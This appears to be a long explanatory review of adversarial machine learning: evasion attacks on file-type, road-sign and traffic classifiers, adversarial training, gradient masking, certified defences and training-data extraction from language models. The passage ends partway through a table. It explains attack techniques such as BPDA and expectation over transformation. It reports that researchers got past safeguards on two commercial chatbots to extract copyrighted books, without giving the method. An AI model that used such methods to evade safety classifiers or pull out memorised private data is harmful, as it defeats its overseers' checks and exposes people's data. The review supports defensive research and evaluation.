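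The ranking by number of queries is misleading about effort. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but drew on extensive knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry on day 42. They were also waiting to see what their rivals did, so 42 days overstates how much they worked. The person who came third worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team apparently left most of the work to a program. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers studying black-box attacks in general count the computing time an attack takes on the attacker's own machines as well as the queries.

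These differences affect how well the rate limits that OWASP recommends would work. OWASP estimates that an attack of 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute, which gives the defender time to notice. At the same rate, the winners' 320 queries would take less than six hours, and the limit would not slow a transfer attack.

### Inputs that still have to work

An attacker can set a pixel to almost any value, but changing an arbitrary byte of a program may stop it from running. A PDF file usually has to begin with an identifying marker, and many formats contain lengths, pointers or checksums that must agree with the rest of the file. Nasr and colleagues therefore changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as comments in JavaScript and PDF files or file names inside ZIP archives.

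Requiring files to stay valid made the attack only slightly harder. When any byte could be changed, five changes fooled Magika on 90% of files. When the files had to stay valid, reaching the same rate took 13 changes. The comparison is rough because the unrestricted test covered 113 file types and the restricted test covered only seven common formats. In most binary formats, many bytes can be changed without making the file invalid, often more than 1,000 of the first 2,048.

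The perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker may change an input, also has much less purpose for malware, because people don't judge a program by looking at its bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that a file with 1,000 altered bytes can still be malware, and they count altered bytes mainly to compare attacks and defences.

People who see a phishing page may not examine it closely, so it can look noticeably different from the original and still get them to type in a password. A phisher can blur a logo far beyond the point where the change becomes noticeable, but removing every sign of the company would presumably make the page less convincing.

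A printed sticker has to work from many positions. The camera sees it from changing distances and angles, in varying light, and through a lens that the attacker does not control. A pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next, so attackers optimise the average over many simulated conditions:

maximise E[L(t(x + δ), y)]

where t is a random change of viewpoint, size or lighting and E is the average over such changes. At each step the attacker applies many versions of t, computes a gradient for each and follows their mean. The approach is called expectation over transformation. Object detectors are harder to fool this way than classifiers, according to NIST, because they examine many overlapping regions of an image at different scales and the attacker has to fool them in several regions at once.

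### Demonstrations against security products

In 2019, researchers evaded two commercial security products. For Proofpoint's email filter, they trained a substitute and used what they learned from it to attack the real filter (public vulnerability number CVE-2019-20634). For Cylance's AI malware detector, researchers found a universal attack, in which one change works on many different inputs. Both cases showed that keeping a product's parameters secret was not enough to protect it. NIST says neither case led to attacks by criminals.

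The test by Nasr and colleagues is much more recent and also involved a live service. Gmail cannot run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. It first looks for signatures of known malware, then identifies the file type with help from Magika, and then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the PDF scanner may never examine the file, so the attacker does not have to fool the scanner.

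Google had published its file-type model, Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version. The researchers confirmed this by sending samples through Gmail and observing similar behaviour. They could therefore compute gradients directly, as a real attacker could have. They then tested an attack with Google's permission. They took a malicious PDF that common antivirus scanners did not detect and altered it to fool both Magika and simpler file-type tools. When they sent it to a second account of their own, Gmail delivered it.

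The researchers also had to remove the ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appears to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. An attachment without the ending may puzzle its recipient, though the researchers designed theirs to open normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The 90% success rate applies only to fooling Magika. The researchers describe just one file for the full route through Gmail, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. Google has since changed the model that Gmail uses, and the researchers say their attacks no longer work against it.

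### Stickers on road signs

In the best-known physical attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, carried out with altered speed-limit signs and without access to the model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars more generally. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from a camera, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each sticker on two publicly available models as substitutes for those in the cars. They drove four 2023 and 2024 cars from best-selling US brands past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They counted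 an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Only one car recognised both types of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model to test. The researchers tried each three times.

The attacks succeeded in two combinations, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfers between research models in the original papers. Both successful attacks involved the stop sign and the same car, and they worked in all three runs. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had a published transfer rate of 18.9%. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. Results on research models are evidently a poor guide to which attack will work on a given vehicle.

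Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of ten independent moments would hide it at all ten only 35% of the time. Memory helps attacks that make a false sign appear, because they need to succeed only once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, such an attack would succeed at least once 65% of the time.

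This explanation fits some of the results poorly. The stickers fooled only one car, which had this memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. Memory surely makes hiding a sign harder, but something else must account for the differences between these cars.

The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. They travelled at 5 mph for safety and started about 50 metres from the sign, so the camera had about 22 seconds to recognise it. At 30 mph it would have had less than four. Three runs are also too few to rule out a sticker that works 30% of the time, since it would fail all three about a third of the time. The low overall rate is still good evidence that a printed sticker won't fool most cars, but the risk is higher for owners of the one vulnerable model.

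### Network traffic in October 2026

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies classifiers that identify an application from its encrypted network traffic. These classifiers cannot read the contents, so they rely on the sizes, directions and timing of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The attacker wants to evade censorship by making blocked traffic look like a particular permitted application. The censor decides after at most 30 packets.

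The attacker controls a program on the user's computer and a relay beyond the censor. Both can only pad or delay packets, without changing their order. By default, padding may add at most 30% to the data sent and delays at most 50% to the duration. The attacker trains on substitute classifiers and never queries the censor.

Wu and colleagues tested this attacker in two settings. In the idealised one, the program has access to all 30 packets before it alters the first. This is impossible on a live connection, and the researchers treat the result as an upper limit. In the realistic setting, the program has access only to the packets so far and cannot change a packet after sending it. The table gives the share of connections that the classifier misidentified as the chosen application.

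| Collection of traffic | Idealised setting | Realistic setting | Best earlier method, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| VANT (encrypted tunnels, 5 classes) | 82.0% | 33.2% | 15.5% |
| UTMobileNet (mobile traffic, 12 classes) | 81.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the two collections are almost equal in the idealised setting but differ by a factor of six in the realistic one, so reporting only the idealised setting would have left out most of what matters to a user. The experiments on censors that retrain also used the idealised setting, and the attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time after four rounds in which both sides adapted. Even the realistic setting is a laboratory test that uses recorded traffic and classifiers from the research literature, so it does not show how well the method would work against a working censor.

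### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers or contestants carried out every successful evasion described so far. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include employees of Meta and the security company Norton, argue that real attackers rely on simple tricks and guesswork. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection then holding more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

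The researchers also examined a commercial detector that classifies web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Phishers had altered the style of the company's name in 25 of these pages, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. Other pages left out the name or logo, and some combined several tricks. Phishers can make these changes without computing a gradient, and they have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

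However, the sample is biased towards this conclusion because it contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-made gradient attack would leave the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so the page would never reach an analyst. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. They concede that they cannot be certain how the phishers made the pages without asking them.

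NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. The count includes only attempts that somebody noticed. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the company's face recognition, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

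Apruzzese and colleagues explain this behaviour by cost and by the design of real systems. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence, which check in turn for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual patterns of behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. The first layer blocks the rapid queries that black-box attacks depend on. A spammer who fails usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. This is a good reason to doubt query counts from laboratory tests, where the model answers every query promptly and consistently.

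Apruzzese and colleagues think attackers would prefer simple tricks to methods that need more computation. But they also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not running the optimisation. If he is right, a good shared tool might make gradient attacks common, but cheaper computing will not.

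Later papers on systems that detect network intrusions mostly agree with Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work for ignoring models that change over time. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or easily query it, and that changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and argues that defenders can reduce much of the risk with ordinary security measures outside the model.

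In reply, Nasr and colleagues accept that very few criminals are known to have used gradients and that a gradient attack is rarely the easiest way to reach a goal, but they offer Gmail as a counterexample. Misleading its file-type model took a few bytes and a published method, which was easier than the laborious programming needed to disguise malware from a specialised scanner. This was possible because Google had released the model's parameters and because that one unprotected model selected the scanner for each file.

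Their reply shows that gradients can be the easier option, but not that criminals use them. Their attack also depended on the kind of knowledge that Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise, since it would have failed if they had left ".pdf" in the file name. Safeguard classifiers are also targets, because anyone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model has a reason to evade them. For any of these systems, the likely method of attack depends on what the attacker can obtain. A company that builds its filter on a published model should expect gradient attacks to be easy, even if every phisher it has caught so far used a blurred logo.

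## How far can classifiers be hardened against evasion?

The most reliable remedy so far is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then trains the network on the result. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images but does nothing to limit the loss on slightly altered versions of them. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, the best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. An ordinary network scores 0% at the same budget.

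### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum–maximum problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical recipe. One training step works roughly as follows:

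1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack every image by projected gradient descent, with a random start, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255.
3. Keep each image's original label and compute the loss on the altered image.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters and move them a small step against it.
5. Throw the altered images away. The next batch faces an attack on the updated network.

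The attack can move an image by the full perturbation budget in four steps, which leaves six to change direction. The parameter update is sound because a small change in the parameters changes the worst-case loss and the loss on the worst-case image at the same rate. The update is sound only if the attack comes close to the worst case. A network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack.

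Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. They use the TRADES loss, which also includes a term for the unaltered image to limit the drop in accuracy on clean images.

Some sacrifice is hard to avoid, and a weighted sum shows why. For a linear classifier with labels y = ±1, the best aligned change lowers the score for the correct class from y·(w·x) to

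y·(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

so each weight costs ε times its size. An input earns its weight only if it favours the correct class by more than ε on average.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 weak inputs, each of which favours the correct class by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 0.3. Adding them up gives the right answer about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 can shift each average from +0.02 to −0.01, which cuts accuracy to about 15%. Suppose there is also one strong input, which is +1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time and cannot be reversed by a change of 0.03. Adversarial training would push the classifier to ignore the weak inputs and rely on the strong one, giving 90% accuracy with or without an attack. Accuracy without an attack would fall by eight points because the classifier would no longer use the weak inputs, which are useful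 but easy to reverse.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many early defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without correcting the classifier's mistakes, so they appeared to work far better than this and to have few drawbacks.

Some defences hide the gradient that an attacker would follow. If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, almost any tiny change to a pixel leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. But some small changes still get through. Adding 0.02 to a pixel at 0.54, for example, makes it round to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The attacker can find such changes with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker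 averages the gradient over many random draws, as they would over viewing angles when designing a sticker to fool a classifier.

Researchers call the problem gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. In the survey *AUTO-ART*, independent researcher Talluri (2026) credits Athalye and colleagues (2018) with showing how systematic it was by breaking seven defences from a single conference. This showed that a defence needs adaptive evaluation, in which the attack is designed by someone who knows how the defence works.

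RobustBench still lists defences whose robust accuracy fell when testers tried further attacks. One network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and suppresses the rest, which makes its output jump as the input changes. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under the standard test to 7.40% when testers repeated some of the attacks from more starting points. Another defence adds a block to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers computed an attack on the existing network and applied the altered images to the new one. This is lower than the 66.56% that the existing network scores without the block.

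MeanSparse, a more recent method, flattens small variations in a network's internal signals. It can be added to a network after training, and RobustBench lists the original network for three of the entries that use MeanSparse. The figures for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, also come from RobustBench.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Original network | With MeanSparse, standard test | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
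|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains disappear when the attack uses BPDA. The results are then slightly below those of the original networks, but nobody designed an attack for the originals as carefully, so the small differences may mean little.

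Diffusion purification adds noise to an input and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes vanish along with the noise. According to Talluri, later work found that earlier tests had computed the gradients wrongly and sampled too little of the randomness, and that the defence collapses when testers correct both errors.

### What AutoAttack and RobustBench measure

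Adaptive evaluation takes skill and time, and two teams may design attacks of very different quality. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits.

The ratio matters because large logits alone can mask a network's gradients. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both by 50 leaves the predicted class the same but brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer may round it to exactly 1 and return a gradient of zero. This scaling doesn't change the ratio. AutoAttack's third component looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that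 help the attack. If it succeeds more often than the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, the documentation for the leaderboard's software, using 50 images and a network from 2019. The network classified 46 of the unaltered images correctly. A plain gradient attack left 29 correct, AutoAttack's first component left 27, and its second left 26. Fifty images are too few to rank networks, but the example shows how testing with a single weak attack overstates robustness. Talluri reports that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 published defences and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

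A fixed suite of attacks can also overestimate robustness, so RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and don't run their own optimisation procedure for each input. Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they have a proven guarantee. The leaderboard also flags suspicious results and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted attack has produced.

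Stronger attacks continue to appear. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes one that exceeds the perturbation limit during its search, then returns within it. In tests on 105 robust models, it beat AutoAttack in success rate and speed. For plain adversarial training, though, the corrections on the leaderboard are tiny. One network fell from 66.58% to 66.56%, and the CIFAR-100 leader fell from 42.67% to 42.66%. This is good evidence that the robustness from adversarial training is real, at least against this kind of attack.

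### The standing in 2026

Mądry and colleagues introduced this form of adversarial training with a network that has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best network reached 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Larger networks and synthetic data each account for some of the increase. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current leader on 300 million images from a generative model in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

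MeanSparse was still in first place in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison from July, lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An adapted attack had already reduced the robust accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) claims a higher robust accuracy than any on the leaderboard. It replaces the last layer of the leading network with one that compares an image's internal features with typical features of each class. Wang reports that this raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% in the same tests, while clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%.

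Wang acknowledges that the new layer obfuscates gradients, and tests it with BPDA, attacks on two smoother substitutes, and Square Attack. This is more careful than most early work. However, Wang designed both the defence and the attack, and the gain of 2.3 points is not much larger than the gain MeanSparse lost. The typical features also depend partly on the other images in the same batch, which makes a result for a single image harder to interpret. It would be unwise to count this as a record until someone else has tried to break the defence.

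### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what an undefended network would achieve. Bunzel compares the two for 186 models from RobustBench, in four settings. The table shows how much the robust models' clean accuracy differs on average from that of the best ordinary model on the same images, and from that of an ordinary network of the same design. The second column gives the current leading model's clean and robust accuracy, from RobustBench and from Croce and colleagues.

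| Images and budget | Leader, clean / robust | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 93.68% / 73.71% | −12.01 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.54% / 84.97% | −7.71 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.66% | −29.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 78.62% / 59.68% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

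The figures for the same design cover only 90 models. For most of the others, Bunzel substituted a related design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design.

I would not be surprised if a buyer and a researcher drew opposite conclusions from the two gaps, and both could be right.

A company should judge how much accuracy it gives up by comparing a robust model with the best one it could otherwise deploy. Comparing it with an ordinary model of the same design better isolates the effect of robust training, but probably understates the loss, because many robust networks were trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. The averages also include old models. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the gap to the best ordinary model is 5.85 points.

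The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of images correctly, or one error in 200. The leading robust model gets about one in 16 wrong, even on images no attacker has altered.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy from hardening is avoidable. A method called MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Compared with the leading robust model, it gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, but it requires running two networks for every image.

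### A forecast of the limit

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the formula

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on the quality of the images. The other symbols are constants that the fit determines.

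The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the researchers equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast AI chips of the time. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends to about a billion times the computation used for any network they trained. It also assumes current methods, and a better training algorithm or network design could change the curve.

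People in a small study looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. The results suggest that people, too, would score only about 90% on attacked images, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack changes the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. If this estimate is right, the target should be about 90% rather than 100%, which leaves the best network about 16 points short instead of 26.

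Nothing since has properly tested the forecast. No new leader has emerged after 2024, which is consistent with a slow rise but may only mean that researchers have lost interest in this benchmark. Wang's 76.4% would also be consistent with a slow rise, if it holds up under further testing.

### Guarantees in place of tests

All these figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. A certified defence proves that no change within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

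Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to get such a proof for large networks. The defender adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the input, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most frequent class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, then the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

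R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With noise of 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing the input only shifts the centre of the noise. The noisy versions of the original and altered images overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change abruptly. In the worst case, the region where the classifier gives the top class has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of 0.5, the top class has a probability of at least 0.91 and the runner-up has at most 0.09. After a shift of 1.16, both probabilities could reach 0.5, so the guarantee ends there.

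The defender has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of votes. If all the votes agree, the noise is 0.5 and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, 100 votes guarantee a radius of about 0.75, 1,000 votes about 1.23, and 100,000 votes about 1.9. Extending the radius therefore takes many more runs of the network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the hundreds or thousands of runs per input rule out real-time use.

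More noise also gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but makes the image harder to classify. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of 0.5 typically moves the input a distance of 28, while the guarantee covers only changes of up to 1.16. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so if the smoothed classifier is wrong about the original image, it is guaranteed to give the same wrong answer for every image within that radius.

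A Euclidean guarantee shrinks when converted to a maximum change per number. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to about 5/255 to all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, less than the usual budget of 8/255. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, the same radius covers less than 1/255.

Other methods limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the gap between the top two scores is 2, and the network's design lets this gap shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that such designs lose clean accuracy and rule out the use of standard pretrained networks. The one network that RobustBench lists as verifiably robust, from 2020, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a stronger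 attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the proof depends on the software that checks it being correct, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Refusing suspicious inputs and limiting queries

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a detector in front of it that rejects suspicious inputs. Some detectors use a second network to look for anomalies, while others calculate statistics from the classifier's predictions. Another kind runs its own attack on each incoming image and measures how much the image must change before its label changes. This assumes that an image already altered to cross a decision boundary is still close to that boundary. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the optimisation and look for a change that fools both the detector and the classifier.

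Tramèr pointed out another reason to doubt strong detection claims. If a detector rejects every successful attack within a distance of 0.5 of the original image, a defender could use it to classify altered images. The defender would search everything within 0.25 of the altered image for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. If the attacker moved the original by at most 0.25, the search area contains the original, and everything in that area is within 0.5 of the original. Any image that the detector accepts must therefore have the right label, assuming that the detector accepts the original and the classifier labels it correctly. The search would be far too slow to use, but it shows that a very good detector implies a robust classifier at half the distance. Since nobody has managed to build a very robust classifier, a nearly perfect detector would be surprising.

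Zhang and colleagues propose a detector with a partial guarantee. If a network's scores change only slowly as the input changes, an attack within the budget cannot push an image far past the decision boundary, so the detector refuses inputs whose top two scores are close. The maximum rate of change is unknown for standard networks, so the team estimates it for each input, and the guarantee covers only cases where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors refused every attacked image within the budget, and the guarantee covered 62–82% of them.

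The number of legitimate images refused depends heavily on the attacker's budget. On ImageNet, with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, one detector caught all attacks but also refused 3.6% of legitimate images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker change only about 650 of an 8-bit image's 150,528 numbers by one step each. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5, the detector refused 93.6% of legitimate images. Adversarial training of the underlying network reduced this to 32.2%. Even at a rate of 3.6%, a service that receives a million legitimate images a day would need a human reviewer or some other check for 36,000 of them.

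Query limits slow black-box attacks but not transfer attacks, and they are less effective when attackers can easily open new accounts. If a decision-only attack needs 1,000 queries and each account may send 100 a day, the attack takes ten days with one account but only one day with ten accounts. The limits therefore suit a bank's face check, where an account can lock after five failures and new accounts are hard to open, much better than a mail filter, where anyone can send messages from new addresses.

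### Robustness to other kinds of change

A network trained to resist one kind of change will not necessarily resist another. In the weighted-sum example, an attacker who can change every input by up to ε can move the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. An attacker whose overall change is limited to a Euclidean length of ε can move it by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single input and another puts 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs. The Euclidean attacker can move both scores equally far, but the attacker with the per-input limit can move the second 100 times as far as the first. Training against the per-input attacker therefore favours relying on few inputs, which is a poor defence against someone who can paint over one small area.

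Adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on foggy images. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog changes the contrast of the whole image, which is a much larger change than the tiny adjustments used in adversarial training. But adversarial training can improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. One of the networks trained at a budget of 8/255 averages 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network.

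A model can do well on average across many attacks and still fail against the one an attacker chooses. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Some of the stronger attacks may have changed the images more than a real attacker could get away with, but it is realistic to assume that an attacker can choose which attack to use.

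The equivalent of adversarial training for the phishing filter is to generate rewritten phishing messages that the filter misclassifies, then train it on them. The amount of protection would depend on which tricks the generated messages contain.

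## How does training data come back out of a language model?

The assistant in the mail system learned from years of customer letters, some of which contain account numbers. A stranger can extract one of these numbers only if the model has memorised it and the stranger finds a prompt that makes the model output it. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the model has memorised nothing, because another prompt might have worked. A successful attempt doesn't prove that the model memorised the text either, because a capable model can guess predictable text it has never seen.

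### The standard test and repeated attempts

Researchers usually measure extraction with a 100-token passage they know was in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). The software picks the most probable token at every step, so repeating the test gives the same result.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how the standard test, which always picks the most probable token, can miss text that an ordinary user could obtain. In one example, the most probable token was correct for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so a wrong one was picked and the rest of the output no longer matched the passage. When each token was instead drawn at random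 from the 40 most probable, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt. The standard test would count this passage as safe, although a user would need only about six attempts on average to get it.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability q that one attempt produces the whole continuation:

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Here each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after all the correct tokens before it. Nobody has to generate thousands of samples to find q. The researcher runs the model once on the true passage and multiplies the probabilities it gave. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so reaching a chance P takes

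n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

attempts. If q is 1%, a 90% chance of seeing the passage takes about 230 attempts.

Small differences in the probability of each token have a large effect on q, because q is the product of 50 of these probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.91, q is 1%. At 0.80 per token, q drops to about 0.0014%, and it takes about 161,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the passage at least once. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it.

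They deliberately recommend no general limit for n and P, because the harm depends on what the text contains. A card number that appears once in several thousand attempts might do harm, since a thief can test each candidate elsewhere, whereas a stock phrase is harmless even if it appears on the first attempt.

### The evidence up to 2023

The early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they established most of the basic facts. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues planted secrets, such as random numbers, in the training text of small language models. They then compared the probability of the planted number with that of every number they might have planted instead. Their measure, exposure, is

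exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. The planted number has an exposure of about 30 if it ranks first among them and 1 if it ranks in the middle. The numbers that were not planted made a very good control group, which many later studies lacked.

In 2021, a team again led by Carlini recovered real training text, including people's names and contact details, from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. A 2023 study found that extraction is more likely when the model is larger, the text occurs more often in the training data, or the prefix is longer. Repetition matters especially for privacy because a private letter may occur only once in the training data, which makes it harder to extract than a famous paragraph that occurs thousands of times.

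Later in 2023, Milad Nasr and his colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. The standard test requires a model to continue a passage, which chatbots don't usually do because developers train them to answer people. The study showed that this training can hide memorised text without removing it.

### Whole books from commercial systems

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire books from four commercial systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on eleven books under US copyright and two in the public domain. They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening and, if it continued the text accurately enough, kept asking for more. They first had to overcome safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

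Output of this length nearly always contains small errors, so an exact match is too strict a test. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall, roughly as follows:

1. Find the stretches of words that the book and the output share, in the same order.
2. Join stretches that at most two words separate, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
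4. Add up the matching words and divide by the length of the book.

Three matching stretches of 70, 40 and 25 words, with one wrong word between each, would count as 135 words, but an isolated stretch of 80 words would not count. This makes the measure conservative, and it also misses passages that a system reproduces out of order.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share recovered ranged from 4.0% to 95.8%:

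| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of requesting the text |
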